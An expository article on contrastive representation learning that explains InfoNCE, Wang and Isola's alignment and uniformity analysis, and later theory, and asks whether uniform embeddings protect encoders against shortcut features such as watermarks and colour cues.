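# Uniformity in contrastive learning and whether it protects against shortcut features

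## Contrastive learning and the question about shortcuts

Contrastive learning trains a neural network to turn inputs, usually images, into vectors that other programs can use. Training adjusts the network's weights so that two altered copies of the same photograph produce similar vectors and different photographs produce dissimilar ones. The photographs don't need labels, so the training set can be as large as the supply of images. In *The Loss Is Not Enough*, Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues (2026) count contrastive learning among the most widely adopted unsupervised methods, with applications from biology to climate science.

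The training objective requires different photographs to have different vectors, but it does not specify which features should distinguish them. A network could separate photographs by the animal in them or by their overall tint, which is much easier to compute but useless for recognising animals. Wang and Isola (2020) showed in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere* that the usual objective favours vectors spread evenly over a sphere, a property they named uniformity. Does uniformity keep two photographs of dogs distinct, and does it stop the network from relying on tint alone?

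### From a photograph to a point on a sphere

The standard example of contrastive learning is SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues built at Google and described in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020). It is still used for comparison, for example as the main contrastive baseline in *Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression* (2026), a study of leukaemia diagnosis.

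Training uses batches of N photographs. The program applies random alterations, called augmentations, to each photograph twice to produce two views. SimCLR crops a random part of the image and resizes it, distorts the colours at random and applies a blur. Two views of the same photograph form a positive pair, and the 2(N − 1) views of the other photographs in the batch are its negatives. With a batch of 8,192 photographs, each positive pair has 16,382 negatives.

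Each view then goes through the encoder, the network that contrastive learning is meant to train. In SimCLR this is usually a ResNet-50, a common image-recognition network, which outputs a list of 2,048 numbers. A projection head, a much smaller network with one hidden layer, typically reduces these to 128 numbers. Dividing the result by its length gives a vector of length one, which is a point on the surface of a sphere in 128 dimensions (a hypersphere). This point is the embedding, and the loss is computed only from embeddings. The similarity of two embeddings is their dot product: 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are on opposite sides of the sphere. Without the scaling, as Wang and Isola point out, the network could increase the apparent confidence of its choices without limit just by lengthening its vectors.

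After training, the user discards the projection head and keeps the encoder's output of 2,048 numbers. The loss isn't applied directly to this output, but Chen and colleagues found that it scored more than ten percentage points higher on image classification than the head's output. They guess that the head removes information about whatever the augmentations vary. In one check, they rotated views by one of four angles during training, then used a small classifier to predict the angle. The classifier was right 67.6% of the time from the layer before the head and 25.6% of the time from the layer after it, where chance is 25%.

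The projection head makes the evidence on uniformity harder to interpret. Theorems about the spread of embeddings concern the points on the sphere, while experiments often measure the layer before the head. Most theoretical work omits the head and treats the encoder as a single map from the input to the sphere.

Researchers usually measure what a network has learned with a linear readout. They freeze the network, train a linear classifier on its vectors with labelled data, and take the classifier's accuracy as a sign of what the vectors contain. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, SimCLR reached 69.3% with a ResNet-50 and 76.5% with a version four times as wide, which matches an ordinary ResNet-50 trained with labels from the start. Low accuracy does not prove that the information is missing, because it may be present in a form that a linear classifier can't read. In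 *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (van den Oord, Li and Vinyals, 2018), a linear classifier identified speech sounds from a contrastive model's vectors with 64.6% accuracy, and adding one hidden layer to the classifier raised this to 72.5%, so some of the information was there in nonlinear form.

### The InfoNCE loss

The same 2018 paper gave the standard loss its name, InfoNCE. It treats training as a multiple-choice question: here is one view, here are some candidates, which of them comes from the same photograph? The loss is the cross-entropy of that choice, meaning the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right candidate. Write p for the similarity between a view's embedding and that of its positive partner, and n₁, …, n_M for its similarities to M negatives. The loss for that view is then

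$$
\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{\exp(p/\tau)}{\exp(p/\tau) + \exp(n_1/\tau) + \dots + \exp(n_M/\tau)}
$$

Training minimises the average of this quantity over many pairs. The number τ is the temperature, which the experimenter normally sets in advance.

Suppose the positive pair has similarity 0.9 and there are three negatives, each at similarity 0.1. At temperature 0.5, the positive contributes e^1.8 ≈ 6.05 and the negatives together contribute 3 × e^0.2 ≈ 3.66. The model therefore gives the right answer a probability of about 0.62, and the loss is about 0.47. At temperature 0.1, the positive contributes e^9 ≈ 8,103 and the negatives about 8.2, so the loss falls to about 0.001 even though the embeddings are the same. The loss can hardly fall further at the low temperature, but at the higher one it still falls noticeably if the negatives move further away.

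Temperature also affects how much each negative contributes to the loss. At temperature 0.5, a more confusable negative at similarity 0.7 weighs about 3.3 times as much in the sum as one at 0.1. At temperature 0.1, it weighs about 400 times as much, so a low temperature concentrates the loss on the negatives most similar to the anchor. In short training runs, Chen and colleagues got their best readout accuracy (64.4%) at temperature 0.1, with worse results at 0.05, 0.5 and 1.

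In the same experiments, doing better at the training task did not always mean a better readout. When Chen and colleagues removed the scaling to unit length, the model picked out the positive about 92% of the time, up from 87.8% in the best scaled run, but the readout dropped to 57%. Shortcuts are a problem because they can let a model do well at the training task without learning something useful about images.

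### Adding labels

Contrastive training can use labels where they exist. In *Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020) kept the two views, the encoder, the discarded head and the temperature, and changed only the definition of a positive. All views in the batch with the same label count as positives, so training pulls together two photographs of different dogs, which label-free training would push apart. For each view, the loss computes the InfoNCE term once per positive and averages the results. With a ResNet-200, a deeper version of the ResNet-50, this reached 81.4% accuracy on ImageNet, 0.8 points above the best earlier figure for that network. ImageNet accuracy does not measure what happens to the differences between one dog and another.

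### Three ways to lose information

Writers on contrastive learning use "collapse" and "suppression" for several failures that have little to do with one another. *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (Xue, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) includes an illustration that helps distinguish them, a set of photographs of dogs and cats. Some of the animals are fluffy, and some have grass or forest behind them.

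In complete collapse, every photograph gets the same embedding. An objective that only pulled positives together would permit this, since identical embeddings make all pairs agree perfectly. The negatives are meant to prevent it by raising the loss. With three negatives, collapse gives all four candidates equal probability, so the loss is log 4 ≈ 1.39 at any temperature, well above the 0.47 of the example. *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning* (2021) confirms that negatives prevent complete collapse but reports a milder form, in which the embeddings occupy fewer dimensions than are available. The protection against complete collapse is not absolute, however. *Semi-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Orthonormal Prototypes* (2025) proves that the gradient of InfoNCE vanishes when all embeddings are equal or lie on one line. Too large a learning rate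 can put a network in such a state, and there is then no gradient to move it out.

Class collapse puts all dogs at one point and all cats at another, which erases the distinction between fluffy and non-fluffy animals. Xue and colleagues define exact class collapse as the case where no linear classifier on the embeddings predicts the subclass (fluffy or not) better than chance. Class collapse is mainly a hazard of supervised contrastive learning, where the loss is lower when photographs of the same class are close together.

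Feature suppression can happen with the embeddings well spread out. Imagine an encoder that arranges the photographs by background and by nothing else. Grass and forest sit in different regions, and dogs and cats are mixed evenly through both. Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, make this exact. Fix the value of one feature, say the species, let everything else vary, and record where on the sphere the embeddings fall. If the resulting distribution is the same for every value of the feature, the encoder suppresses that feature. If the distributions for different values never overlap, the encoder distinguishes it. (Plenty of real encoders will be somewhere in between.)

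Discarding a feature is a fault only if some later use needs it, since the augmentations are partly meant to make the encoder ignore things like exact colour and framing. *Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression* defines suppression relative to a chosen family of target features, and says it occurs when the representation fails to capture at least one of them.

### Shortcut features

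The suppressing feature is often a shortcut. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut feature as one that helps a model do well on test data resembling its training data but fails on data that differ systematically. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using images in which stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network learned to classify by corner, so it did very well on new images made the same way but fell to chance once the shapes could appear in any corner. They also describe a pneumonia detector that had learned to recognise hospitals, for instance by a metal token visible on the X-ray, and combined this with each hospital's pneumonia rate.

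Shortcut features still have no agreed formal definition. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, list three definitions in current use: a feature that fails when the data shift, a feature whose link to the label is not causal, and a feature that small adversarial changes can break. They see all three as describing features that are easy to learn but misleading. In contrastive learning, the working definition is an easy cue that solves the training task but fails in the model's intended use.

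In the star and pneumonia cases, the cue is correlated with a label. Label-free training cannot exploit such a correlation directly. For example, if cows nearly always stand on grass, a classifier trained to predict "cow" can score well by detecting only grass, but InfoNCE does not reward predicting "cow" at all. However, the readout, a linear classifier trained later on the encoder's features, can still exploit the correlation. Shi, Torr and colleagues (2022), in *How Robust is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?*, stress that this classifier is itself prone to picking up spurious cues. They therefore train it on a small amount of data from the shifted setting, to avoid attributing its errors to the encoder.

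A cue that only tells training images apart can be enough to solve the contrastive task, because the task is to tell images apart. *Zero-Flow Encoders* (2026) demonstrates this by adding a different small watermark to the top-left corner of every image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and training SimCLR on the result. The watermarks are unrelated to the labels. Both views of an image share its watermark and no other image has it, so the watermark alone is enough to match the views. The loss quickly dropped to zero, whereas it fell much more slowly without watermarks.

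Chen and colleagues noticed that two crops of one photograph usually have similar colours, and that a histogram of pixel intensities is enough to tell many images apart. They suspected that networks use this as a shortcut, which would explain why colour distortion matters so much in SimCLR. Raising the distortion from one eighth to full strength increased readout accuracy from 59.6% to 63.2%, but lowered the accuracy of a network trained with labels from 77.0% to 75.7%. These results are consistent with their explanation but do not prove it.

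The distinction is between predicting a label and telling images apart, and one cue can do both. Grass predicts cows, and it also separates a pasture from a beach. But it is a weak cue for telling images apart. If half of all photographs showed grass, a view with grass in it would share that cue with about 8,000 of SimCLR's 16,382 negatives, and the encoder would need other features to distinguish it from them. A unique watermark would be enough to distinguish the view from all 16,382.

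### The hope and the objection

Two arguments suggest that contrastive learning should protect against shortcut features. Shi and colleagues argue that training on labels does not push a network to learn a second feature once one predicts the label, whereas a label-free objective pushes it towards representing the whole input. Wang and Isola describe uniformity as preserving as much information about the data as possible. This suggests that the encoder can discard few features if every image needs its own place on the sphere. *Graph Contrastive Learning with Cross-view Reconstruction* (2022) reports a common belief that unsupervised training treats all features equally, but rejects it for contrastive learning.

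The objection is that embeddings can spread evenly using any cue that both views share and that varies enough across the dataset. In a set of animal photos, for example, such a cue could produce the whole spread without the embeddings recording the species. Robinson and colleagues argue that InfoNCE can be at its minimum in such a case. *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses* (Chen, Luo and Li, 2020) reports experiments in which a few bits of easy shared information prevented the model from learning anything else. On this view, uniformity guarantees that the embeddings carry plenty of information, but not that the information is useful.

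## Wang and Isola's analysis: alignment and uniformity

Before 2020, researchers usually justified contrastive learning by InfoMax, the principle that an encoder should maximise the mutual information between the embeddings of two views. This is roughly how much you can learn about one embedding from the other. InfoNCE provides a lower bound on this quantity. But Wang and Isola point out that this explanation doesn't match practice well, since training on a tighter bound can make the representation worse. They instead analysed which embeddings give a low loss when the number of negatives is very large. The claim that an even spread of embeddings preserves information comes from this analysis.

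### Measuring alignment and uniformity

Write f(x) for the embedding of a view x. The alignment loss is the average distance between the two embeddings of a positive pair, raised to a power α that is usually 2:

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\ \text{positive}} \, \| f(x) - f(y) \|^{\alpha}
$$

Embeddings have length one, so the squared distance between two of them is 2 minus twice their similarity. A positive pair with similarity 0.9 therefore contributes 0.2 to the alignment loss. The loss is zero when all views of each photograph map to the same point, which also happens under complete collapse.

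The uniformity loss compares views x and y that come independently from the whole dataset:

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{uniform}} = \log \, \mathbb{E}_{x,y\ \text{independent}} \, \exp\!\left(-t \, \| f(x) - f(y) \|^2\right)
$$

The exponential is the Gaussian potential of the two embeddings. It equals 1 when they coincide and shrinks towards zero as they move apart, faster for larger t. Averaging it over pairs resembles adding up the repulsion between electrons on a sphere, a problem J. J. Thomson studied in 1904. A lower uniformity loss means a more even spread, and the loss reaches its maximum of 0 only when all embeddings coincide.

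For example, suppose t = 2 and four embeddings are spaced evenly around a circle, like the corners of a square. There are sixteen ordered pairs, including each point paired with itself. The four self-pairs have potential 1. The eight pairs of neighbours have squared distance 2 and potential e⁻⁴ ≈ 0.018, and the four pairs of opposite points have squared distance 4 and potential e⁻⁸ ≈ 0.0003. The average potential is about 0.259, and its logarithm is about −1.35.

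| Arrangement on the circle | Mean dot product | Uniformity loss (t = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Four coincident points | 1 | 0 |
| Two coincident pairs at opposite ends | 0 | −0.69 |
| Four evenly spaced points | 0 | −1.35 |
| The whole circle, evenly filled | 0 | −1.58 |

The mean dot product would be a simpler measure of spread, but it has the same value for the last three arrangements. It is zero whenever the points balance around the centre, so an encoder could minimise it by sending half of all photographs to one point and the other half to the opposite point. The Gaussian potential penalises this heavily because half of all pairs coincide.

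Wang and Isola's code leaves out self-pairs, which changes the score little in a large batch but a lot in a small one. Without self-pairs, the square scores −4.40, far below even the filled circle's score with them included. The best possible score also depends on the dimension. At t = 2, it is −1.58 on a circle and about −3.94 in 128 dimensions. Uniformity scores from two papers are therefore comparable only if both use the same t, dimension and treatment of self-pairs.

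### How the InfoNCE loss splits in two

The logarithm of a fraction is a difference of logarithms, so the InfoNCE loss for one view, with positive similarity p and negative similarities n₁ to n_M, is

$$
-\frac{p}{\tau} + \log\!\left( e^{p/\tau} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{n_i/\tau} \right)
$$

The fraction −p/τ falls as the positive pair moves closer together. The logarithm grows with M, simply because a question with more wrong answers is harder. Subtracting log M removes this growth and turns the sum over negatives into an average. The positive's own contribution to that average is at most e^(1/τ)/M, which vanishes as M grows, and the law of large numbers turns the rest into an expectation. Wang and Isola's theorem gives the resulting limit at a fixed temperature:

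$$
\lim_{M\to\infty} \left(\mathcal{L} - \log M\right) = -\frac{1}{\tau}\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\ \text{positive}}\left[ f(x)\cdot f(y) \right] + \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[ \log \mathbb{E}_{x^-}\, e^{f(x)\cdot f(x^-)/\tau} \right]
$$

The part with positive pairs is the alignment loss with α = 2, up to a scale and a constant, and it is lowest exactly when alignment is perfect. The part with negatives depends only on how the embeddings are distributed over the sphere. A perfectly even distribution minimises it, if some encoder can produce one.

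The gap between the loss and its limit shrinks in proportion to M^(−1/2), so halving it takes four times as many negatives. However, the proof's bound on the error also contains the factor e^(1/τ) and the term e^(2/τ)/M. With SimCLR's 16,382 negatives, that term is about 0.003 at temperature 0.5 but about 30,000 at temperature 0.1, which is much larger than the loss can be. The true error may still be small, but the theorem does not guarantee this at the temperatures people often use.

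Wang and Isola show that the even spread is best by reducing the problem to minimising the uniformity loss. For a given distribution of embeddings, define the crowding at a point u as the average of e^(u·v/τ) over all embeddings v. The negative part of the loss is the average logarithm of the crowding. In any distribution that minimises this part, the crowding is the same at essentially every occupied point, so the average of the logarithms equals the logarithm of the average. The problem is then to minimise the uniformity loss with t = 1/(2τ). At temperature 0.25, t is 2.

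It remains to compare the uniform distribution σ with some other distribution μ. Write I for the average Gaussian potential over pairs, and U for the potential that σ creates at a point. Expanding μ as σ plus a difference gives

$$
I(\mu) = I(\sigma) + 2\int U \, d(\mu - \sigma) + I(\mu - \sigma)
$$

An even spread looks the same from every point of the sphere, so U is constant. Because μ − σ also has total mass zero, the middle term is zero. The last term is positive unless μ and σ are identical, because the Gaussian potential is strictly positive definite. Any distribution other than σ therefore has a higher average potential. The mean dot product is not strictly positive definite, which is why it has the same value for the square and the two coincident pairs.

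The theorem assumes that a perfectly uniform encoder exists, which is not guaranteed. Such encoders exist if the inputs have at least as many dimensions as the surface of the sphere and their distribution has bounded density. They may not exist if real photographs occupy a set with fewer dimensions than the sphere's surface.

No encoder can be both perfectly aligned and perfectly uniform on a finite set of photographs. Perfect alignment gives all views of a photograph the same embedding, so N photographs occupy at most N points, whereas a uniform distribution assigns zero probability to any finite set of points. With four photographs on a circle, the encoder can place them at the corners of a square, or it can fill the circle by spreading each photograph's views evenly over its own quarter, which raises the alignment loss from 0 to about 0.38.

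Alignment and uniformity still conflict at realistic dataset sizes. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training photographs. If their views filled SimCLR's 128-dimensional sphere evenly, each photograph's views would cover 1/1,280,000 of the surface, and a round cap of that size extends about 66 degrees from its centre. The average similarity between two views of a photograph would then be below 0.2. A trained encoder is always a compromise between the two goals, and the theorem's ideal of achieving both applies to an unlimited supply of photographs.

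### What the experiments found

Wang and Isola first modified AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, to output points on a circle, which they could plot. They compared three versions on CIFAR-10: one with random weights, one trained with labels, and one trained contrastively at temperature 0.5 with 256 negatives. On held-out images, the contrastive encoder's outputs were the most evenly distributed, and its positive pairs were close together.

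Wang and Isola then trained encoders without labels: 306 on STL-10 (small photographs), 64 on NYU-Depth-V2 (indoor scenes with depth measurements), 45 on ImageNet-100 (a hundred of ImageNet's classes) and 108 on BookCorpus (text from books, with neighbouring sentences as positive pairs). The encoders differed in loss, temperature, batch size, embedding dimension, length of training and starting weights. For each encoder, they measured the alignment and uniformity losses on held-out data, then its performance on a later task, such as classification or predicting depth. The encoders that performed best had low values of both losses.

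If these two properties are what matter, training on them directly should work about as well as InfoNCE. Wang and Isola tested this by minimising only a weighted sum of the alignment and uniformity losses.

| Data and task | InfoNCE alone | Alignment and uniformity losses alone |
|---|---|---|
| STL-10, accuracy | 80.46% | 81.15% |
| ImageNet-100, accuracy | 72.80% | 74.60% |
| ImageNet, accuracy | 67.5% | 67.69% |
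| NYU-Depth-V2, squared error (lower is better) | 0.7024 | 0.7014 |
| BookCorpus, sentiment of film reviews | 77.51% | 73.76% |
| BookCorpus, sentiment of product reviews | 83.86% | 80.95% |

On images, the replacement does as well as InfoNCE or slightly better. The depth result is effectively a tie, because InfoNCE does better by a similarly tiny margin when the readout comes from one layer earlier. On text, the replacement does three to four points worse. Alignment and uniformity therefore account for most of what InfoNCE achieves on these image benchmarks, but something else seems to matter for the sentence encoders.

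Wang and Isola also give evidence that alignment and uniformity affect accuracy causally. They took an STL-10 encoder that they had trained at a poor temperature of 2.5 and continued its training to improve alignment, uniformity, or both. Improving only one property made the other property and the readout accuracy worse, while improving both raised accuracy steadily. Accuracy stayed fairly stable as long as the weight on one property was less than about four times the weight on the other, but a much heavier weight on alignment led to complete collapse.

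All of these tests measure performance on held-out data that resemble the training data. None adds a shortcut feature or measures which properties of a photograph determine where its embedding lies. The image experiments also used the usual augmentations, which researchers had chosen because they worked well on such benchmarks, so these experiments are a poor test of what happens when an easy cue survives augmentation.

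### Does an even spread preserve maximal information?

Wang and Isola use entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a quantity is, to argue for "maximal information". On a finite dataset, the part of the limiting loss that comes from negative samples is, up to sign and a constant, a standard estimate of the embeddings' entropy. The encoder is a fixed function, so an embedding's randomness comes only from its input, and all of the embedding's entropy is information about that input. The uniform distribution has the highest entropy of any distribution on the sphere.

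This argument limits how much information an embedding can hold, but doesn't determine what that information is about. Suppose the hue of a toy's paint and the direction the toy faces vary across photographs as two independent, uniformly distributed angles, and the augmentations change neither. One encoder places each photograph on the circle according to hue alone, and another according to direction alone, so the toy's direction can be recovered only from the second encoder's embeddings. Both encoders have an alignment loss of 0 and a uniformity loss of −1.58. Their InfoNCE losses are also equal at every temperature and for any number of negatives, because their embeddings have the same joint distribution. Zaliaduonis and colleagues call such encoders equivalent with respect to the contrastive loss.

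The cue doesn't have to be evenly distributed across the images. If most photographs have medium brightness, an encoder can spread out the medium values and compress the extremes so that brightness alone fills the circle evenly.

Spreading embeddings uniformly using only a shortcut feature is harder on a high-dimensional sphere, so there is some basis for hoping that uniformity protects against shortcuts. If an encoder varies smoothly with brightness and uses nothing else, its embeddings trace a curve, which covers very little of a 128-dimensional sphere. To spread them further, the encoder has to use more of what varies in the photographs. However, this protection depends on the network being smooth, while the theorem allows any measurable function. The protection is also weak against rich cues such as colour histograms and unique watermarks.

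*Multi-modal contrastive learning adapts to intrinsic dimensions of shared latent variables* (2025) splits the loss differently and gets a similar result. It considers InfoNCE with two encoders, one for each member of a pair, and counts the loss in both directions. The limiting loss then equals minus twice the mutual information between the two embeddings, plus two penalties for the distance between their joint distribution and smoothed versions of it. The penalties favour an even spread. The mutual information term measures only what the two embeddings share, and a bit of shared information about a watermark adds as much to it as a bit about an animal.

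### Other target distributions

Chen, Luo and Li tested whether an even spread over a sphere is specifically what matters by checking whether other target distributions do worse. They wrote a general contrastive loss as an alignment term plus a weighted term that pulls the embeddings towards a chosen distribution. They compared three targets: the uniform distribution on a sphere, the uniform distribution in a cube, and the normal distribution.

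InfoNCE's formula only works for the sphere, so they used the sliced Wasserstein distance for the other targets. To compute it, they projected the embeddings and an equal number of samples from the target onto random directions, sorted both lists along each direction and added up the squared differences between entries of the same rank. They trained towards the sphere with both formulas to check that changing the formula did not matter by itself.

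With a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the linear readout differed little between the losses, especially after more than 200 passes through the data. On ImageNet the losses differed somewhat, but the differences disappeared when the projection head had three layers. A deeper head also made batch size less important. After 800 passes with a two-layer head, InfoNCE reached 69.3% with batches of 512 and 70.1% with batches of 2,048. With a three-layer head, it reached 71.0% and 71.3%.

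A likely reason is that a flexible head can reshape one distribution into another, so the encoder can stay much the same whichever target the loss imposes. The embeddings need to spread out to avoid collapse, but the exact shape of their distribution seems to matter little for what the encoder learns. That makes it less plausible that uniformity on the sphere specifically selects useful features.

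### An energy for the whole population

Several papers from 2026 describe more exactly which distributions InfoNCE produces. In *The Geometric Mechanics of Contrastive Representation Learning*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat the loss with very many negatives as the energy of a population of embeddings. They prove that as the number of negatives grows, the gradient of the loss converges as well as its value, which matters because training follows the gradient. Wang and Isola had proved convergence only for the value.

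Their energy assigns to each point z of the sphere a potential U(z), which is minus the average similarity between an embedding at z and its positive partners. If U is held fixed and the temperature is low, the loss comes close to

$$
\frac{1}{\tau}\int U(z)\,\rho(z)\,dz - H(\rho)
$$

where ρ is the density of embeddings and H its entropy. Exactly one density minimises this expression, and it is proportional to e^(−U(z)/τ). Physicists know this as the Gibbs distribution, which describes how particles at a given temperature settle in a landscape.

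When alignment is perfect, U is −1 everywhere, and the Gibbs distribution is the uniform one, as in Wang and Isola's theorem. When alignment is better in some places than in others, embeddings gather where it is good. If positive pairs have similarity 0.9 in one region and 0.8 in another, the better region is about 2.7 times as dense at temperature 0.1, but only about 1.2 times as dense at temperature 0.5. Cai and colleagues conclude that uniformity is a tie-breaker: alignment determines which regions are acceptable, and entropy then spreads the embeddings out within them. (For encoders of image–text pairs, they find a different energy, in which each kind of input tends to push the other away.)

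The uniqueness result concerns only the density with U held fixed, whereas in training the encoder determines both. Many encoders can produce the same density, as the hue and direction encoders show. A watermark that both views share makes U equally low everywhere, and the tie-breaker then spreads the images out by watermark.

### Near-Gaussian embeddings

When points are spread uniformly over a unit sphere in 128 dimensions, each coordinate approximately follows a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of about 0.09. The approximation improves as the dimension grows. Betser, Gofer and colleagues (2026) use this classical fact in *InfoNCE Induces Gaussian Distribution* to explain why researchers keep finding that contrastive representations look Gaussian.

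They give two derivations. The first assumes that alignment levels off during training, leaving only uniformity to improve. If the lengths of the vectors before scaling are also nearly constant, those vectors look Gaussian too. The second avoids these assumptions by adding to the loss a small penalty that fades as the dimension grows, but it requires that the best possible alignment be achievable with an even spread.

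Betser and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 contrastively on CIFAR-10, and the coordinates of its embeddings were nearly Gaussian. When they trained the same network with labels, the coordinates deviated substantially from Gaussian. They also ran a control in which the hidden variables behind the data were binary. The embeddings were still nearly Gaussian, so the encoder could not simply have been recovering Gaussian variables from the data.

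Their limit on alignment has a consequence for shortcuts. For embeddings whose mean is zero, the average similarity of positive pairs can't exceed η², a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the augmentations. The original photograph determines some share of the variance in each numerical property of a view, and η² is the largest such share over all possible properties. For example, if the augmentation mixes a standard normal input with noise so that the correlation between the input and the resulting view is 0.9, then η² is 0.81.

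But the definition takes the best case over all properties. If a watermark survives augmentation intact, the photograph determines it completely, so η² is 1 even if the augmentations scramble everything else. Stronger augmentation lowers the ceiling only if it damages every cue.

Betser and colleagues specify that their result describes the distribution of all embeddings together. Clusters for separate classes can exist within a distribution that looks Gaussian overall, so a Gaussian appearance is no evidence either way about whether an encoder has separated the species in a set of animal photographs.

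### Natural images and an optimum that ignores objects

In *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images*, Torralba and Weiss (2026) work out an optimal representation explicitly. They assume image statistics are the same everywhere in the frame and choose three simple augmentations: a crop that wraps around at the edges, a random change of brightness and contrast, and a blur that removes all detail finer than some limit.

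An image is a sum of waves of different frequencies. Low frequencies describe broad patches of light and dark, and high frequencies describe fine detail. Torralba and Weiss's representation picks K frequencies, measures the image's power at each, divides each power by its average over the dataset and scales the resulting vector to length one. A wrapped crop shifts the waves without changing their power. Changing the brightness affects only frequency zero, which the representation leaves out. Changing the contrast multiplies all powers by the same factor, which the scaling cancels. The blur doesn't change frequencies below its limit. So the two views of an image always have identical representations. The powers at different frequencies are also nearly independent, and the division gives them equal variance, which is the best possible result under Torralba and Weiss's version of uniformity.

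This works for any K frequencies, and for photographs as well as random noise. A list of frequency powers describes roughly how coarse or fine an image's texture is, and Torralba and Weiss see no reason to expect an arbitrary choice of frequencies to be much use for recognising objects. In this setting, an encoder can reach the global minimum without representing any object.

The proof replaces InfoNCE with a loss that depends only on the variances and covariances of the representation and agrees with InfoNCE when the representation is Gaussian. Powers are never negative, so they are not Gaussian, and the proof does not show that they minimise InfoNCE itself. Torralba and Weiss found that the two losses gave almost the same results in practice. They trained networks with one layer of filters on six synthetic and three real image collections, and for simple augmentations the filters nearly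 always became waves, as the theory predicts. Most of the gain in recognition accuracy on CIFAR-10 came from equalising the variances, which requires no contrastive training.

The exception was the standard set of strong augmentations, which included crops of varying size and shape, mirror images and nonlinear colour changes. With these, the filters became localised and captured more than the equalisation did. This fits the view that the augmentations, more than the spread, determine which features the encoder learns.

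### What Gaussian regularisers miss

Some recent methods keep the target distribution but don't use negatives. LeJEPA, which Balestriero and LeCun introduced in 2025, trains an encoder to make views agree and adds a penalty, SIGReg, that compares the embeddings with a Gaussian along many random directions. Scaling Gaussian vectors to length one spreads them evenly over the sphere, so in theory LeJEPA and InfoNCE have the same ideal solution.

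In *Shared Gaussianization*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) ask how much we can infer about InfoNCE from a good score on such a test. They write the amount by which InfoNCE exceeds its minimum as the sum of a misalignment term and a shortfall in uniformity. The misalignment term is (1 − s)/τ, where s is the average similarity of positive pairs and τ is the temperature. At temperature 0.2, an average similarity of 0.9 gives a misalignment term of 0.5.

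A test that compares only means and variances can miss the shortfall completely. The four corners of the square have mean zero and the same variance in every direction, like the filled circle, so they score as perfectly spread on such a test. The Gaussian potential does better, but Zhao and colleagues prove that the shortfall stays within a constant multiple of the potential's score only if t is at least 1/(2τ). Wang and Isola's usual t = 2 is therefore enough at temperatures of 0.25 and above, but at 0.1, where SimCLR worked best, t would have to be at least 5. With a smaller t, the perfectly even spread is still the only minimum, but fine-grained unevenness may barely change the score.

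The same pattern appears in training. At temperature 0.2, the threshold is 2.5. Encoders that Zhao and colleagues trained with t = 2.5 had a shortfall of 0.022, about the same as InfoNCE's 0.021. The shortfall was 0.18 with t = 1 and 0.29 with matching of means and variances.

Zhao and colleagues also found that an encoder can spread its embeddings more evenly by encoding noise. They generated data in which two views share some content but each has its own random style, and trained encoders with a single Gaussian test on the average of the two embeddings. A separate predictor could explain about 11% of the style's variance from these encoders, but none from encoders trained with InfoNCE. Encoding the random style smooths out clumps in the distribution, and when alignment is nearly perfect, the test hardly penalises the small disagreement this causes between views. Adding an explicit alignment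 penalty removed the style. LeJEPA kept 52% of the style's variance when SIGReg had a weight of 0.1. At a weight of 0.01 it kept none, but its shortfall in uniformity was 0.26, compared with 0.02 for InfoNCE.

Embeddings may be well spread partly because they encode features unrelated to what the views share. InfoNCE avoids this failure because its loss penalizes disagreement between views, but a shortcut feature that both views share causes no disagreement.

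Two other papers question whether SIGReg achieves its target. *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (2026) reports that the penalty can be small even when the embeddings are far from Gaussian, and that it conflicts with alignment. *λ-JEPA Spectral Anti-Collapse Regularization for Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) examines the encoder's output, before the projection head. LeJEPA normally applies SIGReg after the head. On ImageNet-100, applying SIGReg to the encoder's output too made that output look more Gaussian by several measures, but most of its variance remained concentrated in a few directions.

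## Same-class images: grouping, spreading and class collapse

Label-free contrastive training pushes each image away from every other image in the batch, including those of the same class. For a picture of a dog, the push tends to be strongest from other dog pictures because they look most like it. Uniformity should therefore keep pictures of two dogs distinct, but it risks scattering dog pictures among those of cats and lorries. Training with labels instead risks placing all the dog pictures at one point.

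### Uniformity and tolerance

A low temperature concentrates InfoNCE on the most similar negatives. Wang and Liu (2020) point out in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss* that these are often images of the same kind of thing. Suppose a photograph of a dog has one other dog among its negatives, at similarity 0.7, and 1,000 photographs of other things at similarity 0.1. The second dog receives 0.3% of the push at temperature 0.5, 29% at temperature 0.1 and 84% at temperature 0.07.

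A low temperature therefore spreads embeddings more evenly, but mostly by driving similar images apart. Wang and Liu call the opposite quality tolerance, and measure it as the mean similarity between embeddings of the same class. These are their results for ImageNet-100:

| Temperature | Uniformity loss | Mean same-class similarity | Readout accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | −3.92 | 0.09 | 71.5% |
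| 0.3 | −3.69 | 0.38 | 75.1% |
| 0.7 | −3.32 | 0.43 | 69.0% |
| 1.0 | −3.08 | 0.46 | 63.6% |

In Wang and Liu's experiments, accuracy peaked at an intermediate temperature, either 0.2 or 0.3 across their four datasets. They see a dilemma, because the embeddings need to be spread out enough to tell apart, but too much spreading breaks up groups of related images.

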